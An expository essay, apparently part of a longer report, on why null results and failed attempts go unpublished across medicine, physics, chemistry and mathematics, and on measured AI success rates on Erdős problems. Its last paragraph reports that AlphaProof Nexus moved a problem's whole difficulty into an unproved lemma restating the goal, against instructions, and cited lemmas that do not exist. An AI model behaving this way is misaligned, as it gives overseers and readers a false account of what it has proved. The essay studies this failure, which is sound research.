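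Enforcement has been weak. After a reminder, the FDA can send a preliminary notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, then impose fines of up to $10,000 a day. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), found no record of a fine in the previous five years. Turner and colleagues put the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion as of their 2022 update. There are some signs that enforcement is increasing. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the agency sent such letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (GMJ News, 2026) reported in November that the European Medicines Agency had also begun enforcing its disclosure rules.

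Compliance is better where a regulator has more leverage. When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires further studies, or the company promises them. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research showing that companies completed the studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs with such requirements or promises, and that the vast majority of results became public.

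Another criticism is that sponsors register one outcome and report another. For a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registry entries or protocols. In 2019 they reported that 58 of the trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The editors of one journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, defended some changes because an outcome chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor one. That can be a good reason, but readers can judge it only if the article mentions the change. Registration lets outsiders detect switched outcomes, though it does not prevent switching.

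### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, tried to estimate how much freedom researchers had before registration. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so unpublished trials could not have had much influence on the results.

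Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8 percent) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period could measure many outcomes and then present the most favorable one as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been able to choose their primary outcome afterward, about half of the trials might have looked successful.

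The study cannot establish that registration caused the drop, since every later trial had registered and every earlier one had not. Anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened, so registration can't have influenced their original plans, although it could have kept researchers from changing the primary outcome at the end.

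The share of trials finding a benefit fell steeply even among those with demanding outcomes, so a shift toward such outcomes doesn't seem to explain the drop. Many of the early trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Going by the outcomes listed in the paper, among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterward.

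### Registered Reports

Under ordinary registration, a journal can still reject a study because its result is dull. A Registered Report prevents this by having the journal decide before there are any results. The researchers submit their introduction, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. At that stage, reviewers can still ask for a larger sample or a better measure. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome, provided that the researchers follow the plan. Once the data are in, reviewers check only that the researchers did so and that the conclusions fit the evidence. Researchers can add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

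No law applies here, so enforcement is up to editors and reviewers. One of the first large trials of Registered Reports was a 2014 special issue of the journal *Social Psychology*. Its guest editors, Nosek and Lakens, introduced the format as a way to get replications into print, and the issue contained 15 articles repeating important studies. By 2021 more than 300 journals offered the format, though few of the major medical journals did.

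*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

The 96 percent is too high to result from full reporting. If every hypothesis psychologists tested were true and their studies had a power of 0.8, the usual target, 80 percent of the studies would come out positive. Any false hypotheses would lower that figure, and so would lower-powered studies, which are common in psychology according to Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*. Either many negative studies are missing from the journals or researchers adjusted their hypotheses and analyses until the results supported the hypotheses.

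The 44 percent figure may not hold for psychology as a whole, because researchers may choose a Registered Report when they doubt their hypothesis, since the format protects them if the hypothesis fails. More than half of the 71 papers were replications, which researchers often undertake because they suspect the original finding was wrong. Among the Registered Reports that tested something new, about half had a positive result, still far below 96 percent. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, aimed for a fairer comparison by matching each Registered Report with similar ordinary papers. The cleanest test would assign studies to the format at random, as the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes the format, proposed in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (2022).

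### Small studies that find nothing

Some critics think many null results should stay unpublished because the studies were too small to find anything. The older antidepressant trials show how easily a small trial can miss a real effect.

The median trial in that group had about 148 patients. Suppose half took the drug, half took a placebo, and the drug's true effect size was 0.31, the average in the FDA's files. With 74 patients in each group, the standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is about √(2/74), or 0.16. A result is significant only if it is at least about twice the standard error, or 0.32 here, so a trial of this drug would reach significance slightly less than half the time.

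On these assumptions, about half of the trials should have failed even though the drugs worked, and the FDA did judge 49 percent of them negative or questionable. The close match is partly luck, because the real trials varied in size and many had more than two groups. But a doctor who concluded from one of the failed trials that the drug was useless would have been wrong.

The larger the study, the smaller the effects a null result can rule out. If one of these trials had measured no difference at all between drug and placebo, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) would have run from about −0.32 to 0.32, which includes the drug's actual effect. With 1,000 patients in each group, it would have run from −0.09 to 0.09, and doctors could have ruled out a benefit of the size they hoped for.

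Small null studies are still worth reporting because someone can combine them later. A meta-analysis of ten small trials can be as informative as one large trial, but only if the analyst can find all ten.

Leading medical journals publish null results from large trials. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) examined 35 trials of fertility treatment from four such journals. In 25 of them, the treatment made no significant difference to the primary outcome. The share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20 percent in 2010–2015 to 83 percent in 2021–2025. Because a nonsignificant result does not by itself show that a treatment has no effect, the study reanalyzed the trials to measure how strongly each one supported that conclusion.

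### Upper limits and blind analysis in physics

Particle physicists routinely publish searches that found nothing. They report an upper limit, which is the largest effect their experiment could have missed at a stated level of confidence.

The search for proton decay is an example. Some theories predict that protons eventually fall apart, and physicists have looked for this since 1996 with Super-Kamiokande, a huge tank of water in a Japanese mine. If the expected number of detected decays is s, the chance of detecting none is e^(−s), which is 10 percent when s is 2.3. A team that detects none can therefore say with 90 percent confidence that the expected number is below 2.3.

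The team can then convert this number into a minimum proton lifetime. By 2020 Super-Kamiokande had collected the equivalent of 450,000 tons of water watched for one year. That much water contains about 1.5 × 10^35 protons, and the detector would detect roughly 40 percent of decays of the kind physicists most wanted to find. If the average lifetime of a proton is T years, the expected number of detected decays is 0.4 × 1.5 × 10^35 / T. This is below 2.3 only if T is greater than about 2.6 × 10^34 years. The team's calculation, which allowed for uncertainties in the detector, gave a minimum of 2.4 × 10^34 years.

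Theorists can compare such a limit with their predictions. Earlier detectors saw no decays in the 1980s, which ruled out the simplest of the theories that unite the forces of particle physics. Another team can also use the limit to work out how much larger its experiment would have to be to learn something new.

Physicists often protect their results from wishful thinking by fixing the analysis before they see the answer, which they call blind analysis. One method is to hide the part of the data where a signal would appear and use the rest to decide how to filter out background noise. Another is to add a secret number to the measurement. A Fermilab experiment measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, using a clock whose frequency had been slightly altered. Only two people, both outside the team, knew the true frequency. The team learned it and calculated the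 result only after finishing the analysis and agreeing to accept whatever came out.

Blind analysis solves some of the same problems as registration, but laboratories introduced it themselves, and a collaboration of several hundred people can enforce it internally. Teams running big experiments also have little choice about publishing, because a detector can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and everybody in the field knows that it is running.

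Smaller experiments in physics don't always have these protections. A laboratory may make many tiny electronic devices and publish data from only the few that behaved as hoped. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a 2018 paper that claimed strong evidence for Majorana particles, which could be useful in quantum computers. Two other physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, had obtained more of the data and found that the paper left out measurements that did not fit its claim.

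### Failed reactions in chemistry

Chemists have no equivalent of the upper limit in physics for reporting a reaction that doesn't work. They usually record the failure in a laboratory notebook and publish the recipe that succeeded. A failed reaction is partly a null result, because it is good evidence that these ingredients do not yield the product at this temperature, and partly a failed attempt, because some other recipe might.

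*Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016) showed that a large collection of such failures can be valuable. Raccuglia and colleagues entered almost 4,000 reactions from their laboratory's old notebooks at Haverford College into a database. The reactions were attempts to grow crystals that combine organic and inorganic components by heating the ingredients in water. The team recorded each reaction's ingredients, conditions and outcome, which ranged from no solid to a good crystal. They added known chemical properties of the ingredients and trained a model to predict which new combinations would work.

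The team then tested the model on organic ingredients that the laboratory had never used. The recipes it recommended produced crystals 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for recipes that experienced chemists chose by intuition. The model needed data on failures because a model trained only on successful reactions can't learn which conditions lead to failure. The researchers also extracted rules from the model and used them to form new hypotheses about why some reactions fail.

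The comparison covers only one laboratory and one family of materials. The notebooks were also a biased sample, because they included failed reactions but only ones that a chemist had thought worth trying. In 2019, members of the same group published a follow-up in *Nature* on this bias. They found that chemists kept returning to a few popular ingredients and conditions, and that models trained on a smaller set of randomly chosen reactions made better predictions than models trained on a larger set chosen by people.

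### Positive results across the sciences

Daniele Fanelli's *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010) compared how often papers in 20 fields supported the hypotheses they tested. Fanelli sampled papers from each field that contained phrases such as "test the hypothesis", and recorded whether each paper supported its hypothesis fully, partly or not at all. Among the 2,434 papers, full or partial support was most common in psychology and psychiatry, at about 92 percent, and least common in space science, at about 70 percent.

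These figures fit the idea that fields with looser methods give researchers more room to find what they expect. But a field's rate of positive results also depends on how many of its hypotheses are true and how sensitive its studies are. A field that tests only safe predictions with excellent instruments could publish everything and still report 95 percent positive results. The papers in the sample also may not be typical of their fields, because psychologists often write "we tested the hypothesis that", while physicists who publish an upper limit may never use the phrase. Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary papers with much the same search, but they could compare them with Registered Reports from the same field, whereas Fanelli had no comparison group that he knew to be complete.

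### What makes a null result publishable

Published null results come mostly from studies that could have detected the effect if it existed. Physicists show this by calculating how many decays their detector would have recorded, and medical researchers do so by enrolling enough patients. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a treatment has no effect or the experiment failed to detect it.

A null result also gets more attention when people would act on the answer either way. Kaplan and Irvin's sample included two trials of hormone treatment in older women. Estrogen alone did not prevent heart disease, and estrogen combined with progestin did harm. Doctors were prescribing these hormones widely, so the disappointing results mattered more than most successes. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis which estimated that society gained about $140 for every dollar spent on the combined-hormone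 trial. A null result about a treatment that nobody uses, or a hypothesis that nobody believed, interests far fewer people.

The timing of the promise also matters. A researcher who promises, before seeing the data, to publish the results can't decide later that the study was uninteresting, and neither can an editor who has accepted the plan. The researchers who abandoned their TESS experiments had made no such promise, and many of them gave up without submitting a paper to a journal.

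Finally, writing a full paper is a lot of work for a result that may get little attention, so a registry that accepts a table of outcomes can collect results that never reach journals. The Haverford reactions needed even less writing. A single failed reaction would hardly justify a paragraph, but a few lines of data about each one, in the same format as the successes, were enough to train the model.

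## Failed attempts in mathematics

The physicists at Super-Kamiokande observed no proton decays, but they could still calculate a minimum lifetime for the proton because they knew what share of decays their detector would pick up. Mathematicians who fail to prove a statement cannot draw a definite conclusion from the failure, because nobody knows how to work out how likely they were to find a proof if one exists.

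### Why a failed proof is not a null result

Suppose each serious attempt to prove a conjecture has a 2 percent chance of success if the conjecture is true, and no chance if it is false. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the conjecture is true by 0.98, and 50 independent failures multiply them by 0.98^50, or about 0.36. If the chance of success is only one in 10,000, the same 50 failures barely change the odds, multiplying them by 0.995. For a real conjecture, nobody can say which chance of success is closer. The attempts also aren't independent, because mathematicians learn the same techniques and tend to get stuck in the same places.

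Erdős's unit distance conjecture remained unproved for 80 years. Mathematicians generally still believed it when an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

There is also no standard measure of how hard someone tried. Adamczewski and Bloom could give every AI agent the same limits on money and time, but a person's attempt can last an afternoon or, like Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, seven years. Soon after the war, Zygmunt Zahorski tried to answer a question by Stanisław Mazur from the Scottish Book, a notebook of open problems that mathematicians in Lwów (now Lviv) kept in the 1930s. *90+ years of the Scottish Book* (Domoradzki, Stawiska and Zarichnyi, 2026) quotes his recollection that he gave up because the question seemed difficult and artificial. He did not know that it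 was closely connected to a natural question about convergence, so his attempt is evidence mainly about what he found interesting. Per Enflo later solved the problem and received the prize for it in 1972.

Computer searches for counterexamples are an exception. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Researchers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding a counterexample, so any that exists must be larger. This null result sets a bound, as the physicists' did, but leaves infinitely many numbers unchecked.

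### What mathematicians publish instead

Mathematicians rarely publish a failed attempt, but they often publish the useful parts of it, most commonly as a partial result. One example concerns Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, they can exist only when the size is a multiple of 4, and mathematicians suspect that they exist for every multiple of 4. Nobody has proved this, but the smallest undecided size is now 668, according to Domoradzki and colleagues.

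Another form is a theorem that depends on an unproved conjecture. In 1901 Helge von Koch, who hadn't proved the Riemann hypothesis, showed that if it is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most a constant times √x log x. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026, so his result no longer depends on an unproved assumption. A test that counts only complete solutions misses work of this kind. *OEIS Open* accepts only a proof or disproof of a conjecture, but acknowledges that mathematicians also value results connecting a conjecture to a famous open problem.

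Mathematicians also publish counterexamples that rule out a method of proof. Rota's basis conjecture is that, given n bases of an n-dimensional space, one can arrange each basis as a row of a grid so that every column is also a basis. Some hoped to prove a stronger "online" version, in which each row must be ordered before the next is revealed. In *Rota's Basis Conjecture*, tchow8 (2017) told participants in an online collaboration that this stronger version is false for matroids, a more general setting than vectors. This does not refute the original conjecture, but others no longer need to try to prove the stronger version for matroids.

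### A theorem about proofs that cannot work

The most informative kind of failure is a barrier, a theorem showing that a whole class of methods cannot solve a problem. The classic example concerns the open question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² steps for an input of length n. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check within such a bound. For example, a filled-in grid is a certificate that a sudoku has a solution.

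An oracle is an imaginary device that determines in one step whether a given string of symbols belongs to some fixed set. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that P equals NP if every program can consult a certain oracle, but not if every program can consult a certain different one.

In the usual version of the proof, the oracle A answers a problem at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (bounded by a power of the input's length). A fast program that uses A can therefore solve all of those problems. Certificates don't let it solve any more, because a computer with the same modest memory could try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the space, and compute A's answers without the oracle. So P equals NP when programs can use A.

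The set B is built around one question: does B contain any string of exactly n zeros and ones? With the oracle, this question is in NP, because a string in B is its own certificate. The construction goes through a list of all fast programs and makes each one get the question wrong for some n:

1. Choose an n longer than any string that has come up so far, and so large that the program can't ask about all 2^n strings of that length. A program limited to n^10 steps can ask at most 10^20 questions when n is 100, but there are about 10^30 strings.
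2. Run the program, and answer "no" whenever it asks about a string whose status is still undecided.
3. If the program concludes that B contains a string of length n, leave all of them out. If it concludes that B contains none, put in one that it never asked about.

The program is wrong either way, so with B no fast program answers the question correctly for every n, and P differs from NP.

Most techniques available at the time treated programs as black boxes, so a proof that used only these techniques would remain valid if every program had access to the same oracle. No such proof can show that P = NP, because it would also hold with oracle B, where the two classes differ, or that P ≠ NP, because it would also hold with oracle A, where they are equal.

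Someone with a new idea about P versus NP can therefore check whether the argument would still work with an oracle, and drop it if so. The theorem does not imply that the problem is unsolvable, and around 1990 researchers found techniques that it does not rule out, because they stop working when an oracle is added.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier in the 1990s. To prove that a function is hard to compute, researchers often looked for a property that most functions have, that easily computed functions lack, and that a program can recognize fairly quickly from a table of the function's values. Razborov and Rudich called such arguments natural proofs. Such a property would also distinguish truly random functions from the pseudorandom ones used in cryptography. If strong pseudorandom functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume, natural proofs cannot establish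 the result about circuits that many researchers had hoped to use to prove P ≠ NP.

Barrier results, which prove that a family of methods must fail, are rare because establishing one is hard research in itself. Journals publish them, like partial results and conditional theorems, because they are successes. An attempt that yields none of these usually goes unmentioned in the literature.

### How word of failure gets around

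Much of what mathematicians know about failed approaches comes from conversation. A supervisor who spent a year on a problem can tell a student where the argument failed, and a speaker can mention in a talk what didn't work. Knowledge shared only in speech is easily lost. Zbigniew Moroń presented some of his results on cutting rectangles into squares only in a Lwów seminar between 1925 and 1928. Domoradzki and colleagues wanted to compare the Scottish Book with the talks at the local mathematical society, but the society's published reports don't cover its meetings between July 1935 and June 1938.

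Mathematicians may not know that anyone else is working on their problem unless someone tells them. Andrzej Turowicz recalled giving a talk in Lwów in 1939 while the analyst Stefan Banach sat in the audience looking furious. Banach had been working on the same problem and suspected that Turowicz had got his ideas from someone Banach had told. He calmed down when he saw that Turowicz's proof was completely different from his own.

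Lists of open problems often record failed attempts indirectly. Alessandrini introduces the problems in *A small collection of open problems* (2020) as ones he has "struggled with". Stanisław Ulam wrote that the Lwów mathematicians were supposed to give a question considerable attention before entering it in the Scottish Book, though a few trivial ones got in anyway. An entry in such a list therefore suggests that somebody tried to solve the problem, but doesn't show how many people tried, for how long or by what method.

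Some failures are public. On MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, people can explain where they got stuck in an argument, and others may reply with a counterexample. An author who finds a mistake in a preprint on arXiv, the main preprint server in mathematics, can withdraw it with a short note explaining why, and arXiv keeps the earlier versions. When Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P ≠ NP in 2010, mathematicians examined it together online and reached a strong consensus that its errors probably could not be fixed.

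Some attempts would be hard to classify in a count of successes and failures. Juliusz Schauder published a fixed-point theorem in 1930 with a gap in the proof, and later put the general question in the Scottish Book. Robert Cauty published a solution in 2001, but mathematicians found that its approach did not give a correct proof. He then developed a new theory that he believed completed the argument. Domoradzki and colleagues conclude that the mathematical community as a whole has still not accepted it.

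### Polymath and Rejecta Mathematica

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed solving a research problem in the comments on his blog, where anyone could contribute. Participants in this and later Polymath projects posted short, informal ideas as they had them, including ones that led nowhere. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes the result as a readily available public record of mathematical progress.

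The first Polymath project succeeded, and Kalai (2019), in *Ten Years of Polymath*, counts 15 more formal projects after it. Six of the 15 led to a peer-reviewed paper under the collective Polymath name, according to *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021). This 40 percent rate is one of the few human success rates in research mathematics that an outsider can calculate. It is not typical, because well-known mathematicians chose the problems partly because they seemed to suit a crowd, and many people worked on each.

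A Polymath project could publish without reaching its goal. Polymath4 looked for a fast way to find large primes without making random choices. It didn't find one, but it published partial results. Polymath5 worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences of 1s and −1s, and was inactive by the end of 2012. Tao used its results when he solved the problem in 2015.

*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes how other Polymath projects stalled after promising starts. The first ideas ran into obstacles that seemed impossible to overcome, and participation fell too low to continue. Polymath7 stalled on the "hot spots" conjecture, which says roughly that the hottest and coldest points of an insulated plate end up on its edge. A later paper from outside the project used some of its ideas with permission.

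When Polymath12, a project on Rota's basis conjecture, slowed down, its organizer, tchow8, wrote in May 2017 that other priorities had probably intruded on the main participants' lives and that he didn't believe they were stuck. The following year, four mathematicians published *Halfway to Rota's basis conjecture*, which guarantees about half of the columns the conjecture calls for. Anyone who had taken the project's silence as a sign that the problem was out of reach would have been misled.

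Partial work is easier to use in a project made up of many small questions than in the usual project on a few extremely hard problems, according to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025). The paper describes a collaboration on about 22 million questions about whether one simple algebraic law implies another. Participants could test an idea on easier cases and keep the technique for harder ones.

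Another experiment was Rejecta Mathematica, an online journal that accepted only papers other journals had rejected. In a blog discussion of the plan, *Rejecta Mathematica* (2007), one reader remarked that everyone probably discovers at some point that an idea fails for subtle reasons, but there had been no place to tell others. The journal's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) lists "mapping the blind alleys of science" first among its purposes. Authors had to attach an open letter disclosing known errors and explaining why the paper was still worth reading. The editors chose papers based on how interesting they were and did no technical review of their own.

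The first issue of *Rejecta Mathematica* came out in July 2009 with six papers, listed in MAA's *Rejecta Mathematica Offers a Second Chance for Some Mathematics* (2009). Judging by their titles, most were ordinary research that reviewers had rejected, such as a method for improving images, rather than reports of failed proofs. A second issue followed in June 2011, and there seems to have been no third. The journal gave authors little reason to submit. Its editors joked that they couldn't guarantee that appearing there would improve anyone's CV.

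### What "open" means on a problem list

Bloom's website, Erdős Problems, gives each problem a page with its status, references and known partial results, and added comments in August 2025. Users can also indicate that they like a problem, want to collaborate on it, are working on it, or find it difficult or tractable. The site has no field for users who tried a problem and gave up. In December 2025 it showed "None" in all of these fields for each of seven related problems, including one with a $500 prize. Most comments were sporadic, and a problem might get only one, about how hard it looked.

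The label "open" is even weaker evidence of past attempts. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that, in practice, it roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, so it implies only a failed literature search. One of the mathematicians involved had spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before finding that a vaguely titled paper had already solved it. Bloom warns visitors not to assume that a problem listed as "unsolved" is unsolved.

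Solutions, like failed attempts, can be overlooked or go unreported. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Google DeepMind's agent solved a few problems for which nobody could find an earlier solution, but Feng and colleagues thought it plausible that people had solved them years before and never published the answers because they seemed unimportant.

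In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, Huschenbeth (2026) started a discussion about which labels count as open. Bloom gave the example of a statement that someone has proved for all sufficiently large numbers, which leaves a finite but perhaps enormous calculation. He considers it partly a matter of taste whether to call such a problem solved.

Other lists have the same gap. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gathers 12,151 problem records from dozens of sources. It uses statuses including open, partially solved, solved, disputed and withdrawn, but has none for problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Many of the conjectures in *OEIS Open* may never have had a serious attempt, since 47 percent of the conjectures concern sequences whose entries in the encyclopedia have no links or references.

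Some failed attempts are removed from the Kourovka Notebook, a list of group theory problems started in the Soviet Union in 1965. The 2026 issue of Khukhro and Mazurov's *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* marks problems for which an AI system has proposed a solution that mathematicians haven't confirmed. If someone finds a mistake in a proposed solution, the editors delete the proposal.

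### The missing human success rate

Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems. The article doesn't give the number he tried. Nobody appears to have counted how many problems mathematicians attempt or surveyed them about how many projects they abandon. The available studies measure how many problems on a list were solved, or how long the solutions took.

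The Kourovka Notebook is one of the better sources because its editors recorded the problems before anyone knew which would be solved. More than three quarters of the problems from its first two issues now have solutions. That is the share of problems solved by the whole profession over about 60 years, and it is consistent with almost any success rate per attempt. If every problem were equally hard and had received ten independent attempts, each attempt would have needed about a 13 percent chance of success for three quarters of the problems to be solved. With 100 attempts per problem the chance would be 1.4 percent, and with 1,000 it would be 0.14 percent.

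From January 2024 through August 2025, AI did little of the work on the Erdős problems. In that period, 111 problems changed from open to solved, on a list that had grown to nearly 1,000, according to Quanta Magazine. Some changed status only because an old proof was rediscovered. Later figures combine the work of people and AI. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (2026) reports that 576 of 1,221 problems, or 47.2 percent, counted as resolved by October 17, 2026, up from 35.5 percent in the database's first snapshot.

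Estimates of how long mathematicians take to solve problems have also had survivorship bias. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the solution times of 18 famous problems to estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. As a reader pointed out in the comments, the sample included only solved problems, so it excluded the ones that take longest.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to correct for survivorship bias by using 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 still open. The data roughly fitted a constant 1 percent chance of resolution per year, which means an average wait of 100 years, with half of all conjectures settled within 69. They estimated a 41 percent chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. That equals 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance that a conjecture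 first stated in 1971, as P versus NP was, would be settled within 53 years. But they knew the problem was still open in 2012, and at 1 percent a year, the chance of settling it in the remaining 12 years was only about 11 percent.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used a similar Wikipedia list with a method designed for data in which some cases are still unresolved, and found that half of the conjectures were settled within 117 years. If the early Kourovka problems had been solved at a constant rate, half would have been solved within about 30 years. Group theory may be a different case, but the fame of the conjectures on Wikipedia probably explains part of the gap. Hisano and Sornette suspect that Wikipedia omits many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve, because people remember the ones that stayed open longer. Bergal adds that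 old conjectures may be easier to remember if somebody solved them, which would bias the estimate the other way.

None of these studies counts attempts. If a conjecture stayed open for a century, thousands of people may have tried and failed to settle it, or almost no one may have tried. There is therefore no general human success rate to compare with the success rates of AI systems.

### Whether mathematicians should publish more failures

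The best reason to publish more failures is that other people can use them, as Polymath5 and Polymath7 showed. A clear account of where an argument fails could also save someone months of work on the same idea, especially someone without well-connected colleagues to ask.

Failures can also help readers understand a success. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. Such an explanation may start with a simple but wrong approach, show where it fails, and then fix it. These failures are selected and sometimes invented for teaching, so they would not show how often mathematicians fail. But the credit would give people a reason to write down why the obvious approach doesn't work.

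The case against reporting failed attempts is that most contain little that anyone could use. Many end because the person ran out of ideas or time, and "I could not make this work" doesn't show whether the method was hopeless or just needed another lemma. A confident report of failure might discourage somebody who would have found the lemma. Few failures come with a proof like Baker, Gill and Solovay's that the method itself was at fault.

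Writing up the rest of the failed attempts would take time from other research. Suppose a usable account takes a week to write, and one in 50 reaches somebody who was about to try the same thing. That account would have to save its reader about a year to make up for the time spent writing all 50, not counting the time other people spent reading the other 49. Language models can make relevant accounts easier to find, but the mathematician still has to reconstruct what went wrong, often from notes on an idea that stopped being interesting once it failed. A comment under an Erdős problem takes only a few minutes, which is probably about as much effort as most failed attempts deserve.

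## AI success rates on fixed lists of mathematical problems

Several teams have run AI systems on a list of mathematical problems and reported the results for the whole list, so readers can calculate a success rate. The rates range from under 1 percent to 90 percent, partly because some models were better, but also because the lists differ enormously in difficulty and the teams defined success differently.

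### Open problems with answers in prose

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran the largest early test, on 700 Erdős problems. They used their agent Aletheia, which is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. The table shows how many of Aletheia's prose answers passed each stage of checking.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers the verifier marked as potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
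| Answers on which mathematicians reached a definite verdict | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Answers with no known earlier solution | 4 | 0.6% |

Nine of the 13 meaningful answers were to problems that already had a solution in the literature. For five of them, Aletheia identified a published solution that the website had missed. It solved the other four itself, and people later found earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning and found no sign that it had copied these four, but the model could still have learned the ideas during training.

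That leaves four answers that seem to be new, two of which settle only one part of a multi-part problem. An earlier version of the paper listed five. The team's experts judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises.

The true number of correct answers could be higher, because the team did not have enough experts to grade the 488 answers that the verifier rejected. Grading also involved some judgment. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's original solution to Problem 1051, one of the four new ones. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected that it justified an important step only by citing "standard comparison theorems". They never agreed, so the paper instead counts a solution from a later run among the 13.

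Tao estimated a success rate of one or two percent from Ivanisvili and Seven's log. This agrees with Aletheia's rate only if solutions already in the literature count as successes.

Tao also set up a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues listed ten problems for which language models had, on their own, found an apparently new full or partial solution. Ten is about 1.4 percent of 700, but this figure pools the work of everyone who had tried, with any model and any number of attempts. The wiki is a good source for the number of successes, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts, which the wiki can't supply because someone who got nothing useful from a model has no contribution to record.

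### Open problems with formal statements

If a system writes formal proofs, Lean can check them all, so no team has to choose which answers to read. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave AlphaProof Nexus all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures collection.

AlphaProof Nexus works on a proof sketch, a Lean file in which placeholders mark steps that still need proof. A language model revises the sketch, Lean reports any errors, and a specialized program called AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. Several copies of the model do this in parallel. A cheaper model ranks the sketches by how promising they look, and later rounds build mostly on the better ones. The team gave up on a statement after 3,000 sessions of revision.

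AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5 percent. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine to seven numbered problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the system settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other. Whether the seventh is resolved depends on which of several meanings of "density" Erdős had in mind. The other 344 statements also include parts and variants of problems, so the 2.5 percent can't be read as a share of problems.

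Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but they point out that this leaves out most of the search, because they had to run the system on all 353 problems to find the ones it could solve. If each problem had cost $300, the nine solutions would have cost almost $12,000 each. The real figure may well be higher, since failed searches ran all the way to the limit and successful ones stopped early.

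The team also compared AlphaProof Nexus with a much simpler agent, in which copies of the language model work separately with only Lean's error messages to guide them. The simple agent also solved all nine statements, and on most of them it was at least as cheap. This was a surprise, because simple agents had done poorly on competition problems when the team planned the experiment. However, the team tried the simple agent only on the nine statements that the full system had already solved, so the comparison can't show whether it would have solved any of the remaining 344.

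Because the researchers kept the failed attempts, they could examine what went wrong in a random sample of them. AlphaProof Nexus often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. On several problems, the best sketch relied on lemmas that the system described as established results in the literature, but the researchers looked them up and found that they did not exist. Lean rejected all of these sketches, but a reader of a prose version might have missed the gaps.

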